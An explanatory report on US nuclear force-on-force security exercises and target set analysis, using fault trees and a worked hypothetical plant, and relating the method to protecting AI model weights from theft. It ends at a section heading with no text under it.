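# Target sets and pass-fail criteria in US nuclear force-on-force exercises, and their use for protecting AI model weights

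## What a force-on-force exercise is and what it tests

A force-on-force exercise is a staged attack on a nuclear facility by a trained team called the mock adversary force. The facility's armed guards defend it with simulated weapons, and inspectors observe whether the attackers achieve their objective. In the United States, these exercises are part of the inspection program of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. At a power plant, the attackers win if they simulate the loss of an entire *target set*, the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose complete loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel.

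The NRC regulates nuclear plants but does not own or guard them. It issues licenses, conducts inspections, writes and enforces regulations, and plans for incidents (NRC, 2026). The company that holds the license, the *licensee*, runs the plant and provides a private security force. It also writes the *protective strategy*, its plan for using detection, barriers and armed responders to stop an attack. If inspectors find a violation, the NRC can issue a notice, impose a fine, or order changes to the license, up to revoking it.

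Most security inspections look at one part of this arrangement at a time, such as access control, alarm maintenance, guard training or cybersecurity. Force-on-force inspections show whether the parts work together under attack. They made up 18 of the 162 security inspections that the NRC carried out in 2025, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. NRC staff wrote in a February 2026 background paper that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in security plans or other documents.

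### The attackers a plant must be able to stop

A guard force cannot prepare for every possible enemy, so NRC regulations specify a *design basis threat* (DBT), the set of attackers, equipment and tactics that a facility must be able to defend against. According to the NRC's answers to common questions, DBTs have been part of its regulations since 1979, and the agency revises them from time to time.

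The general description of the attack is public, and *Purpose and scope* in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the text in force on 16 July 2026. It describes a determined and violent assault from outside, possibly with stealth or deception, by one group or several, through one entry point or many. The attackers have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know enough to pick out the equipment they need. They have help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the fighting. They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may come by land or water. The rule also covers an internal threat, bombs delivered by vehicle or boat, and cyberattack.

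The public text gives no numbers, such as how many attackers there are or how much explosive they bring. The NRC describes the attackers' characteristics in Regulatory Guide 5.69, which it withholds from the public. When the NRC (2022) announced a revision of the guide, it offered access only to the affected licensees and to cleared people with a demonstrated need to know.

The DBT also limits what an exercise can show. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider twelve factors when revising the DBTs, but did not require it to adopt them. The list in the U.S. Code includes suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, several insiders acting together and threats from the air. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group and a long-standing critic of the NRC, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the agency never required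 plants to defend against attack by jets or drones. The public rule is consistent with this claim, since it lists land and water vehicles but no aircraft.

Foreign governments are also outside the DBT's main focus, which is non-state actors. In its June 2026 proposal to revise the security rules, *modernizing security requirements* (2026), the NRC cites this focus as one reason to let licensees view protected security information on networked computers. A good exercise result is therefore evidence that a site can defend against an enemy that is roughly an armed band with inside help, but only weak evidence that it can defend against anyone stronger.

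### Sabotage and theft

The regulations contain two DBTs. The descriptions of the attackers match almost word for word, and what separates them is the attackers' aim.

*Radiological sabotage* is a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public by exposure to radiation. Theft or diversion involves a *formula quantity* of strategic special nuclear material, which is plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to 20 percent or more in uranium-235. A formula quantity is the amount above which the strictest theft protections apply. Diversion occurs when someone with legitimate access to the material misdirects it.

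Power reactors must defend against radiological sabotage. Their ordinary fuel is enriched far below the 20 percent line, so it is of little use to a would-be bomb maker. Two other sites, BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, hold material much better suited to a bomb. The NRC calls them Category I fuel cycle facilities, and they must defend against both sabotage and theft. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), by the NRC's executive director for operations, simplifies this by assigning theft to the fuel facilities and sabotage to the reactors. The NRC's report to Congress is the better guide here, since it describes the theft design basis threat (DBT) as an additional one for the fuel facilities.

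A saboteur can succeed without leaving the site, but a thief must also get out with the material. There is more public evidence about sabotage than about theft because there are so few Category I sites. In 2025 the NRC conducted 17 force-on-force inspections at power plants and one at a fuel facility.

### What the law requires

Before September 2001, the NRC ran force-on-force exercises at each plant about once every eight years. It suspended them after the September 11 attacks and started a redesigned program in November 2004, with a visit to each site every three years. Congress made the exercises and their three-year interval a legal requirement in August 2005, when the Energy Policy Act added Section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act, the basic statute on civilian nuclear energy.

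Section 170D, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the Commission to conduct security evaluations at least once every three years at the classes of licensed facility it considers appropriate. Each evaluation must assess whether the private security force can defend against the applicable DBT, and must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commission must also mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results, since the company being tested would prefer an easy test. It must ensure that licensees correct material defects in their guards' performance, and must report to Congress every year in both classified and unclassified form. It may suspend an evaluation that would compromise security at a time of heightened threat.

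Congress required exercises and set their frequency, but left nearly everything else to the Commission. Section 170D does not define passing or failing, set a minimum number of exercises per visit or specify who plays the attackers. It requires the Commission to address conflicts of interest only to the extent the Commission "determines to be necessary and appropriate".

The NRC used that freedom in 2026. Since 1 January its inspections have included one NRC-run exercise instead of two, and its inspectors separately observe an exercise that the licensee runs. On 2 April the agency's governing Commission approved further changes. Descriptions of outcomes are now to focus on learning and correcting weaknesses (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), and licensees gain a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop running exercises itself and to observe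 a single exercise conducted by the licensee. Section 170D requires the mock attacks, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) still calls them "required". The statute is less clear on whether observing a licensee's own exercise would satisfy a duty to "conduct" evaluations free of conflicts of interest.

The June 2026 proposal may lead to wider changes. It would revise the security regulations themselves, under a May 2025 executive order that directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens. Public comment closed on 27 July. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026), in the trade publication ISSSource, describes a licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under that order, so the security proposal was probably still pending in late October.

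### One exercise, from approach to verdict

In 2025 an exercise at a nuclear power plant generally began with NRC inspectors touring the site, studying the guards' positions and playing out attacks on a tabletop model. They then wrote a scenario aimed at possible weak points, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. Some weeks later the mock adversary force carried it out, trying to reach the equipment in the chosen target set while the guards tried to get into position to stop them. Both sides used blank-firing weapons and laser gear that registers hits. A separate guard force protected the plant during the exercise. Attackers who reached a piece of equipment simulated its destruction. The inspectors judged the exercise *ineffective* if the attackers did this to every element of the target set, and usually judged it *effective* if the guards protected the set.

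### Why the exercises matter for AI model weights

*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's consent and outside the developer's safeguards. The developer is much like a nuclear licensee, a private company holding something whose loss could harm people who have no say in how well it is protected. Good locks and paperwork are weak evidence that the protection works. Nuclear regulators faced this problem decades ago. They specified the attacker in writing, decided beforehand what would count as a loss, and then had a trained team try to cause it. People who want to protect weights study the nuclear tests for this method, and especially for how they define a loss.

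The pass-fail criterion for a reactor also fits model weights poorly. Guards at a power plant can lose several pumps and still succeed if enough equipment survives to keep the fuel cool, whereas guards protecting weights fail if a thief gets away with a copy. Copying leaves the original weights intact and the model running as before, so an inventory would find nothing missing. The theft of nuclear material is a closer comparison, but stolen uranium is at least absent from the vault, and pursuers who catch the thief can bring it back. Nobody can be sure of recovering a file, because its holder may have duplicated it many times. The likely thieves differ as well, since a foreign intelligence service is an obvious candidate to want a leading developer's weights but is outside the DBT's main focus.

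### What the public can and cannot read

Anyone who borrows from the nuclear exercises has to work from incomplete public information. The NRC publishes a good deal because, as it reasoned in a 2004 policy paper, SECY-04-0191, the public has a legal right to take part in licensing and oversight and cannot do so meaningfully without information about the plants. In the same paper, the NRC defends withholding some information for security reasons. According to the NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, staff decide what to withhold by weighing the possible threat, the consequences of an attack, how closely the information relates to security programs and how available it is.

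The public can read Section 170D, the general text of the DBTs, the proposed rule of June 2026 and the unclassified part of the yearly report to Congress. The NRC has also released the Commission's decision on King's paper of February 2026 and the paper itself, which it had first marked for internal use, except for an enclosure on resources.

The law protects *Safeguards Information*, a category of unclassified security information, from disclosure. Under the regulations in the eCFR, this category includes the document on adversary characteristics; the response forces' size, armament and arrival times; the plans for responding to an attack; and lists that identify particular equipment as vital. The NRC also withholds the enclosure to its yearly report that describes individual findings and exercise results. The inspection procedures for the exercises, one for power plants and one for fuel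 facilities, are nonpublic.

Because of that last omission, outsiders know the tests for a good or bad outcome only from the summaries in reports and staff papers, and the summaries differ. The report to Congress counts an exercise as effective if the licensee carried out its protective strategy in line with approved plans and requirements, while the NRC staff's background paper counts it as effective if that strategy protected the selected target set. Outsiders cannot check either definition against the procedure that inspectors followed. They also cannot judge how hard the exercises were, because the public report gives the number of ineffective exercises in a year but not how many attackers took part, which target set they went for or how long they needed.

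## How target sets are identified

A licensee must identify its target sets before an exercise can simulate an attack on one. Under *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, each licensee must analyze its site, identify the target sets, record the method it used and design its defenses around the results. The licensee chooses the method.

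The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), a manual chapter that took effect on 1 January 2026, gives the fullest public definition of a target set. A target set must be the "minimum" combination of elements (pieces of equipment or operator actions) that would "likely" cause significant core damage or expose the spent fuel "if all" of them failed, "barring extraordinary actions by plant operators".

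### What the wording includes and leaves out

"Minimum" means that a set contains nothing superfluous. If any one element survives, losing the others should not be enough to damage the core. A minimum set need not be the smallest one, since a plant may have one target set with two elements and another with six. Including a superfluous element can change the verdict on an exercise. Suppose that two losses are enough to damage the core, but the licensee's list adds an unnecessary third item to the set. Attackers could destroy both necessary elements, and inspectors going by the list would conclude that the guards had protected the set because the third item survived.

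The words "if all" reflect reactor design, in which safety systems back one another up. A protective strategy may therefore deliberately leave some equipment undefended.

Deciding what is "likely" takes judgment, and the NRC attaches no probability to the word. Damage here means melting that has gone past its first stage and spread beyond one spot in the core. The definition covers only damage to the fuel, so a core that melted inside an intact containment building would still count as a loss even if little radiation escaped. The NRC has begun to move away from considering only fuel damage. For plants that choose to follow *Technology-inclusive requirements for physical protection of licensed activities at commercial nuclear plants* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the relevant category is now the "achievable" target set, and the NRC (2026) has proposed a test that takes radiation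 dose into account.

Because extraordinary actions are excluded, a licensee cannot leave a combination off its list in the hope that operators would save the plant by, for example, dragging a hose through a burning building. Planned and rehearsed actions, however, can be elements of a target set, and attackers then have to prevent them just as they have to wreck a pump.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

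The NRC's first guideline treated essentially all safety-related equipment as vital instead of considering combinations of equipment, and reviewers did not apply it uniformly, according to *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008). Both men worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that has developed much of the method for identifying target sets. *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* (Varnado and Ortiz, 1979) is an early statement of that method, and analysts applied such methods to every US nuclear power plant in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In 1985 an NRC committee recommended protecting only the areas needed to prevent sabotage, instead of every area with safety equipment. The NRC considered this approach without formally adopting it. It took the approach up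 again in 1999 and planned a rule for 2002, but the September 11 attacks disrupted that plan.

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, such as core damage, and works down through its causes to basic events, such as the failure of a particular pump. The analyst joins causes with an "or" if any one of them would be enough, and with an "and" if all of them have to happen together.

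Solving the tree means listing every combination of basic events that would cause the top event. Many of these combinations include events that aren't needed. For example, if losing X and Y is enough, the list also includes losing X, Y and Z. The analyst removes the combinations with unneeded events, and those that remain are the *minimal cut sets*. When the basic events are acts of sabotage, the minimal cut sets are the plant's target sets.

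Licensees can start from the fault trees in their existing probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often accidents would damage a plant. *National Approach to VAI and Target Set Identification* (Osborn, Sandoval and Prasad, 2020), a joint presentation by Sandia and the NRC, starts from the "level 1" part of such an assessment, which covers events from the initial problem to core damage. It uses the cut sets from that part to work out what to protect.

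A tree built for accident analysis still needs changes before analysts can use it for sabotage. Safety analysts can neglect a combination of six independent failures because it would almost never happen by chance, but attackers can cause it deliberately. Sabotage analysis also starts from different conditions. Varnado and Whitehead tell analysts to assume that the plant loses offsite power as the attack begins. Analysts should also assume the loss of all equipment outside the *protected area*, the zone inside the plant's security fence, unless its continued operation would make matters worse. Attackers can break coolant pipes and main steam lines unless radiation or other conditions would disable the attackers before they finished.

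Other assumptions favor the plant. Analysts need not assume that a vital pump happens to fail or be out for maintenance during the attack. But they must cover every operating state, from full power to refueling, because a plant may depend on different equipment in each. A licensee can plan separate protection for each state or choose one arrangement that covers them all.

### A worked example

A hypothetical plant has two cooling systems, trains A and B. Each train needs its own pump (PA or PB) and its own power supply (EA or EB), and both draw on one shared source of water, W. Operators can also connect a backup, O, by hand, and it has its own water. The core overheats only if the ordinary cooling and the backup both fail.

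Let each letter stand for the loss of that element. Train A fails if PA or EA fails, and train B fails if PB or EB fails. Ordinary cooling fails if the shared water goes or if both trains fail. The whole tree fits on one line:

core damage = O and [W or ((PA or EA) and (PB or EB))]

To solve it, start with the innermost part. Attackers who want to stop both trains must pick one thing from each, and two choices for train A times two for train B give four pairs: PA with PB, PA with EB, EA with PB, and EA with EB. Losing W does the same job as any of these pairs. That makes five ways to stop the ordinary cooling, and each of them damages the core only if O fails too. The five target sets are:

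- {W, O}
- {PA, PB, O}
- {PA, EB, O}
- {EA, PB, O}
- {EA, EB, O}

No other combinations belong on the list. W, PA and O is not a minimum combination, because destroying only W and O would damage the core. Destroying PA, EA and O would leave train B running.

To prevent core damage, defenders must protect at least one element of every target set. If they leave any set entirely unprotected, attackers who find it can cause core damage without meeting a defended position. The same piece of equipment may belong to several sets, so defenders do not necessarily need to protect a different piece for each one.

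*A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities* (2005), another Sandia report, describes a mechanical way to find the defenders' options. The analyst negates the fault tree, which turns every "and" into an "or" and every "or" into an "and", and lets each letter stand for the survival of an element instead of its loss. For the invented plant, the new tree is:

core safe = O or [W and ((PA and EA) or (PB and EB))]

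It has three minimal solutions. The guards can hold O alone, W with all of train A, or W with all of train B. The table shows which elements of each of the five target sets the guards still hold under two of these solutions and under one plausible mistake.

| Target set | Guards hold O | Guards hold W, PA and EA | Guards hold W, PA and EB |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W, O} | O | W | W |
| {PA, PB, O} | O | PA | PA |
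| {PA, EB, O} | O | PA | PA and EB |
| {EA, PB, O} | O | EA | nothing |
| {EA, EB, O} | O | EA | EB |

The guards in the last column protect as many components as those in the middle column, but they still lose. They saved a pump from one train and a power supply from the other, so neither train can run.

If the licensee cannot take credit for O, perhaps because operators would take too long to connect it, O drops out of every set, leaving {W}, {PA, PB}, {PA, EB}, {EA, PB} and {EA, EB}. Attackers then need to destroy only W, the shared water, and the guards must protect both W and one whole train.

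### Target sets and vital areas

Guards protect equipment from attackers by defending the place it is in, so regulations use a second concept, the *vital area*, for the rooms and enclosures that contain a plant's vital equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations requires vital areas to lie within the protected area, so that anyone must pass at least two physical barriers to reach the equipment. Licensees must lock and alarm these areas when nobody is in them. The control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station always count as vital areas.

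A target set is a combination of elements that attackers must defeat in full, while a vital area is a single place with physical protection. One vital area may contain elements of many target sets. Some elements may lie outside every vital area, or even outside the protected area, and the licensee must document these and account for them in its protective strategy. Allowing elements outside the protected area is more permissive than the older Sandia assumption that everything there is lost.

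Analysts get from one concept to the other by replacing each act of sabotage in the fault tree with the place where an attacker could commit it. In the invented plant, suppose that both pumps stand in one pump hall, each power supply has its own room, the shared water comes in through an intake building, and the backup equipment sits in a shed. The five equipment sets shrink to three sets of places:

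- the intake building and the shed
- the pump hall and the shed
- both power rooms and the shed

The sets that combine one pump with one power supply have dropped out because both pumps are in the pump hall, where attackers can destroy them without visiting a power room. Varnado and Whitehead use "target set" for a combination of places, whereas the NRC's definition refers to equipment and actions. The two usages describe the same attacks, but the number of sets of one kind is a poor guide to the number of the other.

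The defenders' choices again come from the negated tree. In principle, any one of them would prevent sabotage, so Varnado and Whitehead let the licensee choose based on the effect on safety and emergency response, the ease, effectiveness and cost of protection, and the reliability of the equipment and operator actions involved. The cheapest choice for the invented plant appears to be guarding the shed. But this would be fragile because everything would depend on a single backup that people must connect by hand, which fits poorly with the regulation's requirement for defense in depth.

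The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear cooperation, describes much the same method in *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), which replaced its earlier advice on vital areas. Analysts build a logic model of sabotage, walk through the facility to check where things are, replace the acts in the model with the areas where they could be carried out, and select a set of vital areas. The guidance covers operator actions as well as equipment, and it includes attacks from outside the site. Analysts work back from the radiological consequences that national governments consider unacceptable, whereas the NRC's definition starts from damage to the fuel.

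This kind of analysis identifies what to protect but does not cover what happens after a loss. Cohn, Sandt and colleagues, in *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, point out that security analysts assume imminent core damage once attackers sabotage any vital area. The invented plant shows where this assumption comes from. If the guards protect only W, PA and EA and concede everything else, losing EA could complete the set {EA, PB, O}. It does so only if the attackers have also destroyed PB and O, and even then the core takes time to overheat. The assumption is cautious, but it can make a partly successful defense look like a total failure.

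### Operator actions as elements

The backup O is a piece of equipment together with something that people do. Varnado and Whitehead allow credit for such an action only if it meets six conditions:

- Operators have enough time to complete it between the sabotage and the start of fuel damage.
- Conditions in the area, such as heat, smoke or radiation, allow people to go there.
- The attackers cannot interfere.
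- The necessary equipment is available and ready, which may mean keeping it in a vital area.
- Approved procedures exist.
- Staff train on those procedures in conditions like those of the attack.

The ban on interference is probably the hardest condition to meet, because it depends on what attackers can do as well as on whether the equipment works. A backup that works well after an earthquake may be useless if a gunman can see where operators have to connect it.

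Treating O as one element also hides its parts. Suppose the backup needs a hose, H, and a crew, C. Attackers can defeat it by destroying the hose or stopping the crew, so "O" in the fault tree becomes "H or C". Each of the five target sets splits in two, so the plant now has ten. For example, {W, O} becomes {W, H} and {W, C}. Guards who planned to protect only O must protect both the hose and the crew.

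The NRC's rules for crediting operator actions are in Regulatory Guide 5.81, which the public cannot read. The NRC's *Target Set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the notice announcing a revision of the guide, describes it as covering how to analyze, document and reevaluate target sets, and which operator actions may count. The NRC revised the guide to clarify points raised in inspections and discussions with stakeholders. It accepted comments only from people with a need to know, and withholds the 20 it received. According to the NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, an index of such guides, the first version dates from November 2010 and a further draft from July 2024. The public can use the six conditions from 2008 to understand the reasoning behind the credit, but inspectors may apply different conditions today.

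### Digital equipment and cables

Licensees must consider cyberattacks when they identify target sets. The simplest way is to add a cyberattack as another cause of failure under an existing element. For example, pump PA stops if someone blows it up, if its power supply fails, or if an intruder in its control system switches it off. The list of target sets stays the same, but attackers can now disable an element without going near it.

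Shared digital equipment can cause more serious problems because it can create new target sets. Suppose that one controller, D, runs both pumps in the invented plant. An attacker who disables D stops both trains, so {D, O} is also a target set. If guards protect the water, pump PA and its power supply, all the machinery of train A survives, but the pump does not run without D. Guards can stop an intruder from physically reaching the controller, but a corrupted instruction may arrive over a network or may have been in place for weeks.

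Cables raise a similar problem. If the cables for both power supplies run through one tray, cutting the tray has the same effect as destroying EA and EB. Varnado and Whitehead do not let a licensee leave that tray out of the analysis on the grounds that attackers could not tell it from dozens of others, which makes sense when the design basis threat includes an insider. They also require analysts to consider equipment that starts or opens when it should not, as can happen in a fire.

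### When the list is incomplete

An omission from the list can mislead the guards about what they need to protect. Suppose the licensee of the invented plant overlooks {EA, EB, O}. Holding the water and both pumps would then appear to be enough to defend the plant without relying on O, because each of the four remaining sets contains W, PA or PB. But attackers who cut both power supplies and disable the backup would still damage the core, because even undamaged pumps cannot run without power.

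Hidden dependencies lead to the same kind of error. In the example, the backup, O, has its own water. If a later change connected it to the shared source, W would become a target set by itself, since losing it would stop both the trains and the backup. A licensee still using the old list would believe that attackers had to destroy at least two things. Its guards might win an exercise by holding the backup after the attackers had simulated the loss of W, even though a real loss of W would have left the plant with no cooling.

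Target sets change often because plants do. While workers have pump PA apart for maintenance, train A is already out of action. The target sets are then {W, O}, {PB, O} and {EB, O}, so attackers who go after train B need two successes instead of three. The Code of Federal Regulations requires licensees to track changes to target set equipment, account for them in the protective strategy and amend the documented sets where appropriate. Varnado and Whitehead suggest temporary measures during maintenance, such as designating and protecting another area that contains duplicate equipment. During a long shutdown, a licensee may stop treating an area as vital, but staff must search it carefully for sabotage devices and check that the equipment works before the plant returns to a state in which the area matters.

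Exercises are a poor way to catch errors in a licensee's list of target sets. The attackers go for a selected target set, and if inspectors choose it from that list, nobody attacks a set the list omits. A good result then shows that the guards can defend what the licensee thinks is important, but someone has to check the engineering to find out whether the licensee is right.

### How the NRC inspects the lists

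Through the first half of 2026, NRC inspectors had a separate procedure called "Review of Power Reactor Target Sets". They completed it 22 times in 2025 and reported no findings, according to the NRC's report to Congress. That year, 26 cybersecurity inspections produced 41 findings.

The absence of findings may mean that licensees are good at this work, having used fault trees for decades. But the inspections were also short. King's February 2026 paper put the normal effort at nine hours per plant every three years, the smallest yearly average of the eleven security procedures then in use. In nine hours, an inspector can look at the records, follow some recent changes to the plant and question a few of the sets, but rebuilding the plant's fault tree to look for missing combinations would probably take far longer. The absence of findings is therefore only modest evidence that the lists are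 complete.

If inspectors find a fault in a target set list, they assess it under the general process for security findings. The NRC's process for exercise results explicitly excludes such faults, so a licensee can have an effective exercise on its record and a defective target set list at the same time.

The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had agreed to retire eight procedures, including the separate one for target sets. Most of the inspection changes were due to take effect on 1 July 2026. A broader yearly inspection called "Security Performance" now covers target sets and seven other subjects, including access control, guard training and equipment maintenance. King proposed at least 64 hours and four samples for each of these inspections, with inspectors choosing the samples based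 on the plant's current activities and past performance.

Inspectors who suspect a problem with a plant's target sets can now check them more often than every three years, for example after a major change to the cooling systems. But they can also skip target sets year after year, because their four samples need not cover all eight subjects. King conceded that one drawback of the plan was that some areas might no longer be inspected at regular intervals. Target sets could easily be neglected, because the plan directs inspectors toward past problems and gives them little reason to examine a subject with no recent findings.

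## Which target sets count: attacker capability, mitigation and radiation dose

The event at the top of a fault tree is the harm a licensee must prevent, and it determines which combinations of losses are target sets. As of early December 2026, the regulation for operating reactors names two such harms, significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. On 26 June 2026 the NRC proposed changing the objective to preventing a release of radioactive material large enough to give people near the plant more than a set dose. Licensees could then concentrate on "achievable" target sets, the ones that attackers could realistically use to cause such a release.

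The NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The executive order behind the proposal, signed on 23 May 2025, gave the agency 18 months to finish its new rules, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The deadline was therefore 23 November 2026, and in February the NRC planned to publish the final security rule on that date. By 1 September the planned date had slipped to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The final rule may differ from the June proposal, and operating reactors remain under the core damage objective until it takes effect. The optional regulation that already uses achievable target sets came with the NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026.

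### From core damage to dose

The June proposal identifies the doses only by section number. The figures are in section 50.34 of the NRC's regulations, which sets the same limit, 25 rem (0.25 sievert), for a hypothetical person at each of two places:

- At the boundary of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor where the licensee controls who may be present, the person must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period after the release begins.
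- At the outer boundary of the low population zone, a surrounding area with few enough residents that authorities could probably protect them in an emergency, the person must not receive more than 25 rem during the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

The dose is the "total effective dose equivalent", which combines radiation from outside the body with radiation from material a person has breathed in or swallowed. Twenty-five rem is five times what a radiation worker may ordinarily receive in a year. The NRC uses the figure to judge reactor designs against hypothetical accidents, and according to a footnote to section 50.34, it is not meant as an acceptable emergency dose for the public. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a separate revision of its reactor licensing and siting rules, including the part that contains section 50.34. The security proposal cites that section instead of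 stating a dose, so any new figure there would also apply to the security objective.

Core damage comes earlier in the chain of events than a dose to the public. A steel reactor vessel, a containment building and some distance usually separate melting fuel from a person at the boundary. A licensee gets no credit for any of these under the existing objective, but under the proposed one it could count everything that keeps radioactive material away from the public. The proposed objective is broader in one respect, because it covers releases "from any source", which could include a waste tank as well as the core and the spent fuel.

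The NRC's main reason for the change is that the rule should work for many kinds of reactor, including those without a conventional core. In some molten salt designs, for example, the fuel is liquid during normal operation, so melting cannot serve as a sign of damage. Dose is also closer to the legal meaning of radiological sabotage, which depends on danger to the public. Core damage is an indirect measure of that danger and may be a poor measure for some designs.

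However, dose is much harder to work out than core damage. To show that attackers could damage the core, an analyst needs to know which cooling equipment is left and how long the fuel can go without it. To estimate a dose, the analyst must also predict how much material escapes, when it escapes and how the wind carries it. The dose also depends on where the site's boundaries are, since the same release gives a smaller dose farther away. A limit on one person's dose leaves out other harms, such as contaminated land, a long evacuation or the loss of the reactor.

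### The test for an achievable target set

A target set is achievable under the proposal if it meets three conditions:

- **Capability.** The attackers in the design basis threat (DBT) are able to compromise, destroy or disable it.
- **Mitigation.** Once the attackers can no longer interfere, the harm cannot be mitigated before a release that exceeds the reference doses.
- **Irreversibility.** Losing the set leads irreversibly to doses above those values.

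A licensee can make a set fail the capability condition through design, for instance by putting a pump behind more concrete than the DBT attackers' explosives can breach. Outsiders can seldom check such a claim, because the NRC does not publish how much explosive the attackers have. The proposal does not let licensees assume that their guards will succeed when they identify target sets, but they may count the delay guards cause when judging whether operators have time to act.

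Operators can help before or after a target set is lost. Before the loss, a planned action can be one of the set's elements, like the hand-connected backup in the invented plant. The proposal would write the conditions for crediting these preventive actions into a public regulation. The conditions are nearly the same six that Varnado and Whitehead listed in 2008, with the added requirement that the equipment be dedicated to the task and kept in position. Mitigation starts after the equipment is lost and the attackers have been stopped. It works if a crew that starts when the attack ends can finish before the large release.

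The irreversibility condition is met when, after the loss, an excessive radiation dose can no longer be prevented. Damage that only ruins the reactor for its owner does not count. For example, if a small reactor can shed its heat through the walls of its vessel, attackers may wreck every pump without causing a dose near 25 rem. The condition overlaps with the one on mitigation, because if the crew can still prevent the release, the outcome is reversible.

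### One invented set put through the test

In the invented plant, the set {W, O} consists of the shared water supply (W) and the backup that operators connect by hand (O). If the attackers destroy both at hour 0, the core suffers significant damage at hour 3. If nobody intervenes, the containment fails at hour 12, and a person at the exclusion area boundary receives 40 rem in the next two hours. A crew can bring in a portable pump from elsewhere, but needs five hours after the fighting ends to do so. The pump's water would arrive too late to save the core, but would keep the containment intact if it arrived before hour 12.

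The table shows the result for this set and for three variations on it.

| Situation | What happens | Significant core damage? | Achievable target set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack ends at hour 1 | The pump starts at hour 6 and prevents the large release | Yes | No |
| The attack ends at hour 8 | The pump could start only at hour 13, after the release | Yes | Yes |
| No pump arrives, but a stronger containment holds | The highest dose at either boundary is 4 rem | Yes | No |
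| W is behind a barrier that the attackers cannot breach | The reactor keeps its water | No | No |

The two criteria disagree in the first and third situations. Guards who allowed either situation would have failed to prevent core damage, but the target set would not count as achievable under the proposed test.

In the first two situations, the classification depends entirely on when the attack ends. The cutoff is hour 7, because the crew needs five hours and the release comes at hour 12. The mitigation condition does not specify the hour by which licensees should assume the attackers have been stopped. If a licensee assumes that the attack ends at hour 1, it can take {W, O} off its list of achievable sets. But somebody has to end the attack, and the licensee uses the same list to decide how strong its defenses must be. An optimistic assumption about the defenders could therefore justify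 having fewer of them. The ban on assuming the guards' success is presumably meant to prevent this, but it is hard to reconcile with a test that counts repair time from when the attackers are no longer a problem.

### What the result would require of a licensee

A licensee would have to apply the test to every target set, because attackers need to achieve only one. The licensee's duties would then depend on whether any sets remained and whether it had relied on "active measures" to rule out the others. These measures include operator actions, mitigation, detection, alarm assessment and armed response.

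**No achievable sets, without active measures.** The plant's design alone would keep doses below the limits whatever the DBT attackers did. The licensee would be exempt from the rest of the main physical security regulation, including its requirements for armed responders and a program to test them. It would still have to follow rules on drug and alcohol testing, cybersecurity, protecting sensitive information and vetting people with access. An exempt plant might have no guard force to test in a force-on-force exercise. The law would probably allow the plant to go without these exercises, because it lets the Commission decide which classes of facility need such evaluations.

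The same proposal applies similar reasoning to spent fuel in dry casks. Moving all the fuel at a closed plant into casks removes the target sets connected with the reactor. The NRC would therefore let licensees protect the casks under a less strict regulation that does not require them to defend against the DBT.

A licensee whose plant has no achievable target sets, but only because of active measures, would need a physical security plan, a training plan, a contingency plan and a cybersecurity plan before loading fuel. It could limit its protection program to ensuring that those measures would be carried out during an attack. For example, if a portable pump keeps {W, O} off the list of achievable sets, the licensee has to ensure that the crew can deliver the pump. These measures include armed response, which makes the ban on assuming the guards' success more puzzling. One way to reconcile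 the two is to credit guards for the time they gain but not for defeating the attackers. The NRC could make this clearer in the final rule.

**Some achievable sets.** The licensee would have to comply with the whole regulation. It would need to be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize the DBT attackers at all times, and so prevent a release above the reference doses. The proposal is still looser than the existing regulation. It would drop the fixed minimum of ten armed responders and let each licensee determine its own number. With Commission approval, a licensee could rely entirely on off-site responders. The proposal would also replace "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance", though the Commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice and that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

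The NRC is inconsistent about who would have to do this analysis. Its explanation of the proposal describes achievable target sets as something for licensees that voluntarily adopt the new objective, but the proposed regulation states that each licensee "must identify achievable target sets". The NRC also says in the explanation that existing licensees would not have to change their current programs, so it probably intends the requirement to apply only to licensees that adopt the new objective.

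### Would a meltdown still count as sabotage?

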